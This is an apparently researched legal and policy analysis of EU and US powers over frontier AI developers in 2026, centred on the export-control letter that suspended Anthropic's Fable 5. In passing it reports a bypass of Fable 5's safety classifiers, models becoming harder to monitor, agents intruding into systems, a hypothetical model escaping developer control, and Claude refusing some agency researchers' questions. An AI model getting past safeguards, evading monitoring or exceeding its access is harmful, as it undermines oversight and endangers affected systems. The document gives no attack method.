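The AI Office prefers to begin with informal talks, called "technical compliance dialogues", and may use its formal powers if these are not sufficient, according to a European Commission FAQ. The talks began before August 2026 and are separate from the structured dialogues that can lead to binding commitments.

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information within weeks of gaining its new powers. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. More than 30 companies received them, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Some requests concerned security, outside testing and monitoring after release, and others copyright and training data.

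Euronews reported that the AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's intrusions because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). It sent them more specific questions on 6 November. Virkkunen said that all the companies had answered the August requests, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. The Commission was now asking how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them, which incidents had affected Europe and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that newer models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

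Virkkunen said OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents to the AI Office, but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

To check the answers, the AI Office needs its own testers. Christoph describes the unit that oversees systemic-risk models as small, and cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain to increase the staff supervising general-purpose models to at least 160 by 2030. The Commission has appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing and is building secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission will also need developers to cooperate. Before it had formal powers, it spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and Anthropic agreed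 only in June 2026. The Commission can now demand such access and can fine a developer that refuses.

Using the powers could provoke political retaliation. The Next Web reports that President Trump threatened the EU with substantial tariffs after it fined Google under a different law in July. In November, Pour Demain and two other organisations wrote to EU leaders asking for full enforcement, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. Two members of the European Parliament and several researchers supported the letter. Virkkunen says a formal investigation is possible, but the Commission had not announced one by early December.

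## How did the US government use export law to shut down Claude Fable 5?

The United States has no federal statute like the AI Act, but its government forced a frontier model off the market about seven weeks before the European Commission's powers began. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. He relied on export law, which companies mostly encounter when selling goods such as advanced chips abroad. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it cut off access for everyone.

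### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Fable 5 was for the public and had stronger safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. The US government and UK AISI had helped test those safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that the US government had also approved the release, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

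Within days, the government learned that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, says that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that the company refused. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on a Friday. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by Spencer Fane, the law firm that later sued the government on behalf of one of Anthropic's customers.

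The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to any country or giving any foreign person access, "wherever located", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Under the export statute, anyone who deliberately breaks the rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine per violation, so Anthropic could hardly keep serving foreign users while it disputed the requirement.

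The letter did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted the model withdrawn for everyone and knew that Anthropic had no other way to comply. This is plausible, because an official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences.

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. On 26 June, Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he kept the right to change the list at any time and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. He lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access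 to Fable 5 the next day.

Anthropic had to accept conditions that gave officials some influence over its unreleased models as well as the two released models covered by the order. In his letter of 30 June, quoted in The Indian Express (2026), Lutnick recorded that the company would look for security risks in the models and address them, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on standards and releases for these "and future models". Anthropic also trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but interrupts harmless coding work more often. It promised the government earlier access to its most capable new models, with staff and computing power to help test them. Lutnick could reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

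### How serious was the danger?

Anthropic considered the finding minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the technique had revealed a few simple, previously known software flaws, and that other public models could find them too. After more testing, the company reported that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one piece of code Fable 5 had written to show how to exploit a flaw. It said nobody had found a "universal" method that unlocked a wide range of the model's hacking abilities. The company argued that if such a narrow finding justified a recall, no frontier developer could release anything.

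Sacks described the same finding as enabling a cyber weapon to operate, and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. Another official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). In his letter, Lutnick warned instead that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, but he gave no details.

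On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better case about what the Amazon researchers found. Its claims were specific enough to rebut, but the government published no rebuttal. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. However, Anthropic ran its own tests and had a lot of money at stake, and its first statement left out the exploit code, which it acknowledged only on 30 June. It is also unclear how much more a determined attacker could have obtained with the same technique, and officials may have had secret intelligence about who was trying.

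The government's motives were also in doubt because it was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models and had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein cites reports that officials had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities.

### The legal steps

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS normally publishes a list of controlled items, so companies can plan for the controls. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination and sometimes the buyer.

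In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which added the weights of the most powerful closed models to the list. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. Rozenshtein therefore dates the change too early when he writes that President Trump rescinded the rule immediately on returning to office. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives the right month, May 2025, but also calls the announcement a rescission. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) still called it a non-enforcement policy in June 2026, and an opinion column, Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), said in November that the administration had "moved to rescind" the rule. The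 control on weights may therefore still be in the regulations, but Lutnick did not rely on it.

He used an "is-informed" letter instead. BIS can write privately to a company to say that it now needs a licence for a given export. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation that usually precedes a new rule. In 2022, for example, BIS told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its most advanced AI chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that these letters usually concern particular buyers and often precede a public rule. This letter covered every foreigner in the world, which was unprecedented.

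Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, lets BIS require a licence for a specific export if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a military intelligence service, or support its work, in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave this concern some factual basis. But the letter also covered people from countries the regulation doesn't name, such as a Canadian accountant. Lutnick did not explain why only a worldwide ban would work, though the government might answer that a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account from Canada.

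The second ground, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert cited by Reuters said the department had never used this power. The statute expressly mentions informing a person that a licence is required, which supports the use of a letter. However, the government is supposed to identify the technologies first, through a process involving several agencies and public comment. Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick to ask whether he had followed that process (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026). In July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary (S&P Global, 2026). He was comparing is-informed letters with ordinary licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy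 departments also review. That explains why those departments did not have to approve the letter, but it does not show that the government had properly identified the technology.

The order also relied on the idea of a deemed export to cover people inside the United States. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a Chinese colleague there, the law treats this as an export to China. Sharing technology with US citizens or lawful permanent residents does not count as a deemed export. The rule also requires a "release" of technology or source code, which roughly means that the foreign person sees it or someone communicates it to them.

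### Does answering a prompt release technology?

The rules fit fairly well when an Anthropic employee can open the model's weights, because that employee has access to the technology itself. But an ordinary customer only types questions and receives answers. The weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls, and the customer never sees them or the model's code.

BIS had long treated this kind of access as outside its rules. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Mayer Brown notes that companies have widely relied on these opinions and that they were still on the BIS website in June 2026. BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology does not by itself count as a release. Advisory opinions are not statutes, and BIS can change its view, but a company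 threatened with prosecution would have a strong complaint if BIS did so in a private letter that took effect the same evening.

The regulations on deemed exports support the same conclusion. They cover source code, the instructions that programmers write and read, but exclude object code, the version that a computer runs. A company can therefore give a foreign national in Boston a working copy of a program in object code without making a deemed export. It would be odd if letting the same person send questions to a program on someone else's server counted as one. This argument applies only inside the United States, because sending object code abroad can be an ordinary export. For customers abroad, the advisory opinions matter more.

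A bill in Congress, the *Remote Access Security Act*, also suggests that the department lacked the power it used. The bill would let the department control "remote access", meaning a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than the item's location. The Secretary would first have to determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) reports that the House approved the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January. If existing law already covered remote access, most of the bill would be unnecessary. Courts give such inferences limited weight, though, because legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt.

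The government could make three arguments in reply. One is that access to a model amounts to a release if enough of its answers can transfer its abilities. In a technique called distillation, a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories extract its models' abilities this way. *Harvard Law Review* replies that a skilled engineer can also work backwards from object code to source code with enough effort, yet the regulations exempt object code. Because distillation takes so many questions, it would also justify limits on mass use more easily than a ban on a customer who asks ten questions a day.

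The government could instead treat the model's answers as the controlled technology. The export statute defines technology to include information necessary to develop or use another item. If a model wrote instructions for building export-controlled attack software, sending them to a foreign customer would look much more like an export. Rozenshtein considers this reading arguable, but says it justifies blocking all foreigners only if Anthropic's filters cannot stop the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed. Lutnick's letter is also a problem, because it restricted the models as a whole and, as Mayer Brown points out, did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help to produce.

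The broadest argument is about officials' discretion. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) points out that export law has always covered intangible technology, and that the cautious course is to stop a possible leak first and examine the technical merits afterwards. Congress has also long accepted the department's power to define deemed exports, although they involve no shipment across a border. Judges tend to defer to officials on how serious a security threat is, but they are less likely to defer on whether answering a customer's question is an "export", because that depends on what Congress wrote.

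The order was probably lawful in keeping foreign employees from the weights, if the department had properly made the weights subject to export controls. Its legality was much more doubtful for customers, whom it mainly affected.

BIS has since claimed more authority over remote access. On 16 November it issued an interim rule on remote use of advanced AI chips and servers, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. The rule concerns physical goods already under export control, so it does not establish that access to a model is an export. The Senate had not passed the Remote Access Security Act by mid-November. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December to add three export bills to the annual defence act, but it does not name the Remote Access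 Security Act among them.

### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

A customer brought these questions to court. Legion LegalTech, an American litigation software company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it filed *Legion LegalTech v. United States* in the federal district court in Washington. It asked the judge to vacate the order and said it would also seek an injunction against enforcement, according to The Next Web (2026).

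The Export Control Reform Act exempts the department's decisions from the statute normally used to challenge federal agencies. A plaintiff therefore cannot simply argue that the decision was unreasonable or that the agency skipped the usual consultation. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion instead claimed that Lutnick had exceeded his powers under the Act and the law on economic emergencies. Such a claim is harder to win, but the advisory opinions and the wording of the deemed export rule would have given Legion a serious argument.

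Legion dropped its suit after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the court never decided the case. Legion could have argued that the dispute wasn't over because Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the order, but it no longer had much to gain. With no judgment against it, the government can send a similar letter to another developer, which would have to decide within hours whether to obey.

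### A power without a standard

The order's main advantage is speed. The letter got the model offline the same evening, and a process lasting months would have been useless if Fable 5 had been about to help an enemy attack a power grid. The European Commission would normally have to hear the developer first, and the US Federal Trade Commission would have to ask a judge.

But Lutnick did not have to show that the model had crossed any published threshold, and Anthropic had no hearing before the order took effect. The House members asked what evidence the department had, whether other models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restrictions lifted. Public rules would have settled the last two questions in advance. Kessler told the committee that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that CAISI does the department's assessments.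 The government has not published that evaluation, and its contents matter more because CAISI reportedly praised the safeguards.

The order also harmed some of the people it was meant to protect. Mythos 5's users were defending software against hackers, and Axios reports that allied countries lost some of their cyber capabilities when the model went offline. Rozenshtein warned that excluding Anthropic's foreign staff could keep out the researchers needed to fix the problem. The foreign staff regained permission to use Mythos 5 after two weeks.

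Export law offers a more regular way to act. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a temporary control on models with specified technical abilities, using a category the regulations already provide for new technologies. Developers would then know the threshold before releasing a model, and the same rule would apply to all of them. BIS would need a reliable way to measure those abilities, and it would still have to defend the claim that giving customers access to a model counts as an export.

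So far the government has preferred negotiation. CNA reported that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners in late June at the government's request, and that Sam Altman objected to "the government picking the customers". An executive order of 2 June had made cooperation before release voluntary, but companies are under considerable pressure to cooperate. Kessler told Congress that they now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not.

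### Where export law stops

The Fable 5 order looked like a complete shutdown only because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality. As the table shows, the legal power is narrower than the effect it had in this case.

| Activity | Can export law stop it? |
|---|---|
| Sending secret weights to another country | Very probably, once the department validly requires a licence |
| Giving a foreign employee in the United States access to the weights | Probably, as a deemed export |
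| Answering a foreign customer's prompts | Doubtful under existing law; the Remote Access Security Act would strengthen the department's case |
| Answering prompts from US citizens and permanent residents in the United States | No |
| Training or internal use in the United States by staff who are citizens or permanent residents | No |
| Distributing weights that the developer has already published | Generally no, because the regulations exempt published material |

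A developer that verified every user's identity could comply with the next letter by blocking only foreigners. An American criminal could still use the bypass that had worried the government. The Remote Access Security Act would not change this, because it too applies only to foreign persons.

The limits of export law matter even more before a model is released. Suppose a company trains a model in Texas that can design new biological weapons, and only its American staff use it. Nothing leaves the country and no foreign person gains access, so there is no export to license. If a third of the research team were foreign nationals, a letter could bar them from the weights. That might badly delay the training, but the rest of the team could lawfully continue.

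## What other powers does the US executive have, and what could courts strike down?

Export law cannot stop an American developer from training a model with American staff or offering it to American customers. The President and his departments have other tools, including a voluntary testing programme, control over defence contracts and emergency powers over the economy. None clearly lets the government stop an American company from training a model or releasing it domestically, and officials who tried to use one that way would have to defend the attempt in court.

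### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Secretary's letter to Anthropic. He had called off a signing ceremony in May, reportedly after several technology executives objected, and the version he signed was narrower than the draft, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026).

The final text of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' advanced cyber capabilities and to set a threshold. A model above the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and codebreaking, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. Because the threshold concerns only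 cyber capabilities, the order would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

The departments also had to design a voluntary framework that lets developers ask whether a model still in development is covered. A developer can also give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before it plans to release it to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. This limited release may last for weeks before the public gets the model.

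Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for new models. Officials therefore cannot use the section as authority for licensing, but section 5(a) preserves every power that agencies have under other laws. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the Fable 5 shutdown a stark contradiction of the order. The shutdown did conflict with the order's spirit, but it did not breach section 3(c), because the Commerce Secretary relied on export law. Anthropic could not have sued over a breach anyway, because section 5(c) gives companies no enforceable rights under the order.

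The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This is of little use against a developer whose agents break into a system by accident, because the main federal hacking offences require intentional access or intentional damage.

### The unpublished framework and GPT-5.6

The administration had finished the framework by 3 August, when an official confirmed this to reporters without describing its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). It did not release the text, and Democrats in Congress were still asking for answers in October (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). As of 13 October, outsiders did not know which models the framework covers or whether a developer that joins may still share its models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many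 Open Questions*). Nobody appears to have published the text since.

OpenAI went through a version of the process before the framework existed. In late June, the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI released the model on those terms on 26 June.

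The initial group had 20 partners, according to Quartz (2026), and Sam Altman told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI gave a milder account in public, saying that it shared names and the government gave feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). OpenAI judged that the strongest version had not reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in its safety policy. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, that version found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, so the request delayed general release by about two weeks.

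### Is this licensing?

Several critics, including some who have worked for Trump, think the government is in effect requiring developers to get approval before releasing models. On the day GPT-5.6 came out, Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the June order had really set up an involuntary system of advance approval, and that the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 proved it. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that the government was turning existing powers into "a backdoor licensing regime". The Center for American Progress says the Fable 5 shutdown implicitly threatens every developer that receives a request.

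One reason to call the arrangement cooperation is that the June order does not require developers to consult anyone before releasing a model and contains no penalty. OpenAI described its limited release as a voluntary, short-term step and said that such a process should not become the "long-term default". Developers may also want the government's help, since the NSA knows things about cyberattacks that they do not, and the order lets officials share their assessments. OpenAI's decision to delay Astra in August suggests that a company may hold a model back for its own reasons.

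The defenders are right on the legal question. But a company deciding whether to refuse a request has to consider what the government might do next, and the Fable 5 letter showed how fast it can act. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form but with a substantial process for government review before release. For a developer with many foreign customers, such a request differs little from a licence condition.

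The arrangement is in some ways worse than licensing for both developers and the government. A licensed developer would normally know the criteria, get a decision by a deadline and be able to appeal. Anthropic could not rely on the government's reported approval of Fable 5 even three days after the release. The government cannot compel a developer to submit a model, and may never learn about one used only in-house. The secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress gives the example of officials granting one political party early access to a model before an election and denying it to the other. There is no evidence that officials have done this, but published criteria would make it easier to check.

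### Powers designed for other threats

The government also has older national security powers that it could try to use against a developer. The table shows what each requires and how far it could reach.

| Power | Trigger | Could it stop training? | Could it stop release in the United States? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain designation | A supplier's product could put defence systems at risk | No | No, only use in government work |
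| Defense Production Act | The President considers an order necessary or appropriate for national defence | Not directly, though it might divert computing power | Very doubtful |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | A declared emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad | Doubtful for an American developer | Doubtful for an American model |
| 2019 order on information technology | Technology linked to a foreign adversary creates an undue or unacceptable risk | No | Possibly, for a model from a country such as China |

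**The supply-chain designation.** The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, used this power against Anthropic after a contract dispute. It wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic agreed except for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop these exceptions (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). When it did not, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes.

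Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. On 27 August, a judge in California ruled in its favour, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The judge also held that Hegseth had breached the statute, section 3252, and had denied Anthropic a fair process. The government gave its whole rationale in a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions Anthropic challenged. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

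On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation was made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", whereas Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority concluded that the government did not have to show malice. It accepted evidence that Claude had refused to answer some questions from researchers at one agency, and thought it reasonable to fear that the model might fail to cooperate during a military operation. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). On 13 October,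 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The designation that survives lets the department keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts, including work by subcontractors. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) advises contractors that they may have to report where they use Anthropic's models and stop using them on government work. Anthropic told the court it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The designation does not stop it from training models or selling them to everyone else. The dispute is a poor precedent for safety regulation, because the department was punishing a developer for refusing to remove limits on its model.

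At the same February meeting, Hegseth threatened to use the **Defense Production Act**, a 1950 law, to make Anthropic supply its models without the two restrictions. The California judge saw a contradiction in treating a company as essential to national security and then, within days, as a danger to it.

The Act lets the President require companies to accept defence orders and fill them before other work. He can also allocate "materials, services, and facilities" to promote national defence. A company that deliberately disobeys commits a crime, but the maximum fine is only $10,000, and individuals can be imprisoned for up to a year. Most of the Act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them.

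A President who wanted to stop a training run might try to allocate the developer's data centres to military work. This would use a power meant to increase defence production to prevent production. If he wanted to control sales of a model to the public, the model would also have to qualify as scarce and critical, because the Act allows control of the general civilian market only for such materials. A hosted model is hard to describe as scarce when the developer can easily copy it, although the chips that run it may be scarce.

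The Act is more useful for getting information. President Biden's 2023 executive order relied on it to require developers to report training runs above 10^26 floating-point operations and the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. A later President could impose a similar duty, which would help officials learn about a dangerous model before its release but would not by itself let them block the release.

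**Emergency economic powers.** The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the basis of most US sanctions, lets the President block or prohibit transactions involving property in which a foreigner has an interest. He must first declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes at least substantially from abroad. Deliberate violations carry up to 20 years in prison.

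The Act could support a ban on providing a model to people in China, for example. It is much less suited to stopping an American company from training a model in Texas and selling it to Americans. The government might point to foreign shareholders, such as Japan's SoftBank, which has invested in OpenAI, to show a foreign interest in the property. But it would still have to trace the threat to a foreign source, and a model that escapes its American developer's control is mainly a domestic danger. The government would have a better argument if foreign spies were trying to steal the weights, but that would justify stronger security more readily than a halt to training.

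Congress also exempted the import and export of "information or informational materials", whatever their format. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington relied partly on this exemption when he blocked the first Trump administration's ban on new downloads of TikTok. A developer could argue that published weights are informational material too. The government could reply that the exemption does not cover items already subject to certain export controls, and that people use weights to perform tasks and do not read them. The government has a better argument for restricting a hosted model, because Treasury rules exclude from the exemption material that does not fully exist at the time of the transaction, and a model writes each answer only when a user asks for it.

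**The 2019 order.** In May 2019, Trump used the same emergency law to let the Commerce Department prohibit deals in information technology from companies owned by, controlled by or subject to the jurisdiction of a foreign adversary. The department has to find a serious risk, such as sabotage to American networks or catastrophic effects on critical infrastructure. In 2024 it used this power to ban Kaspersky, a Russian company, from selling antivirus software in the US and then from sending updates to existing American customers.

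The department could probably do the same to a chatbot run by a Chinese developer if it had good evidence of risk. It could not stop the training in China or retrieve weights already downloaded. The exemption for informational materials would again be an obstacle to banning Americans from downloading them. The order does not cover a model made by an American company with no such foreign ties, however dangerous the model is.

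### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Trump responded to the intrusions of summer 2026 by signing the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. He did not ask Congress for a stronger power. The companies promised internal controls during training and deployment, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the work. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the Accord does not call for immediate legislation and suggests only that turning the commitments into law may make sense "over time".

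Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that, at a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. A company that misses these dates breaks no law, but if it falsely told customers that it had met them, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive. Companies that cooperate may also face antitrust risk, because the signatories promised to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

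Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, heads it, and its members include leaders from the FTC, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. It is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. No statute gives the Force authority to stop a model. Its members can use only their own agencies' powers, so any legally binding demand to a developer would have to come from a body such as the FTC.

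The Justice Department has set up its own task force to coordinate AI investigations and lawsuits, according to National Law Review. It also works under existing laws. When asked, department prosecutors must notify the task force before they open a case or bring charges. This could make enforcement more consistent but also slower.

### Would a stop order violate free speech?

If the government ordered a developer to stop, the developer would probably invoke the First Amendment, which protects speech. In a post quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, considers the First Amendment questions the most important legal ones in the field. He also thinks developers need a better argument than the familiar claim that code is speech.

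That claim comes from two disputes over encryption in the 1990s. Export rules required Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, to get a licence before publishing the source code of an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a federal appeals court in California ruled that such code is expression, because programmers use it to communicate ideas. The court struck down the licensing rule as a prior restraint, a restriction that blocks speech before it happens. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional, and this one lacked firm time limits and review by a judge. The court later withdrew the ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before they did. *Bernstein* is therefore not binding precedent.

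In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about a law professor who wanted to post encryption code online, another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that the government has more freedom to regulate what code does than the ideas it conveys. Courts can uphold a rule aimed at the code's function if it serves an important interest and does not restrict much more speech than necessary.

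Model weights have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than source code, because nobody reads billions of numbers to learn the developer's ideas. A model's answers look much more like speech, but courts have not settled whether they are. In the *Garcia* case over the Character.AI app, the judge was not ready to hold that a chatbot's output is speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive information.

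The government's best reply to a free speech claim is that it is restricting what a machine does, such as breaking into a hospital's computers, regardless of the ideas the machine expresses. It could cite *TikTok v. Garland*, in which the Supreme Court in January 2025 unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The Court accepted that Congress was worried about a foreign adversary collecting Americans' data. The government's argument is strong for a halt to training or for limits on a hacking tool, but weaker if the danger lies in the words themselves, such as instructions for making a weapon. Even then, the government has occasionally won. In 1979 a federal judge blocked a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb, though the government dropped the case after similar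 information appeared elsewhere.

An order also fails if its purpose is to punish a developer for its opinions, and the developer then does not have to prove that its model is speech. Anthropic proved such a purpose in California. In the same dispute, the Washington appeals court found no causal link between the company's public statements and its designation, which it attributed to the failed contract talks. The outcome of such a case therefore depends heavily on the evidence of motive. Officials would be much harder to accuse of retaliation if they had published a technical standard and applied it to every developer.

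Informal requests could also be challenged in court. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech on their behalf. A customer who wanted GPT-5.6 in June might have argued that the White House coerced OpenAI in this way, but would have had to prove that the request involved a threat. That would have been difficult because OpenAI said it had agreed voluntarily.

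### Must the government hear the developer first?

The Fifth Amendment guarantees due process before the federal government takes away property or liberty. Normally the government must tell a company the reasons for an order and give it a chance to respond before the order takes effect. In *Ralls* (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., applied this even to a national security decision by President Obama, who had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell wind farms near a Navy site. The court ruled that the company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it.

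A developer that received a letter like the one sent to Anthropic could make the same complaint. The government would reply that an emergency cannot wait for a hearing, and the Supreme Court has accepted that argument in other industries. In *Hodel* (1981), it upheld a law that let inspectors immediately halt surface mining that endangered the public. But that law set specific criteria for a halt and gave the mine's operator a prompt hearing afterwards, while the Fable 5 letter included no such criteria and offered no prompt hearing.

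The judges in the supply-chain cases disagreed about urgency. The California judge found no emergency that justified skipping a hearing, especially since the government was still pursuing a contract with Anthropic. The Washington court accepted the need for speed because the Iran War began within days of the dispute. It also treated the skipped procedures as a harmless error and noted that Anthropic had been able to respond, although its answers did not change Hegseth's findings. A developer outside the defence supply chain would have a stronger claim than Anthropic did, since a ban on its main product would harm it far more than losing a customer.

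### Did Congress authorise the order?

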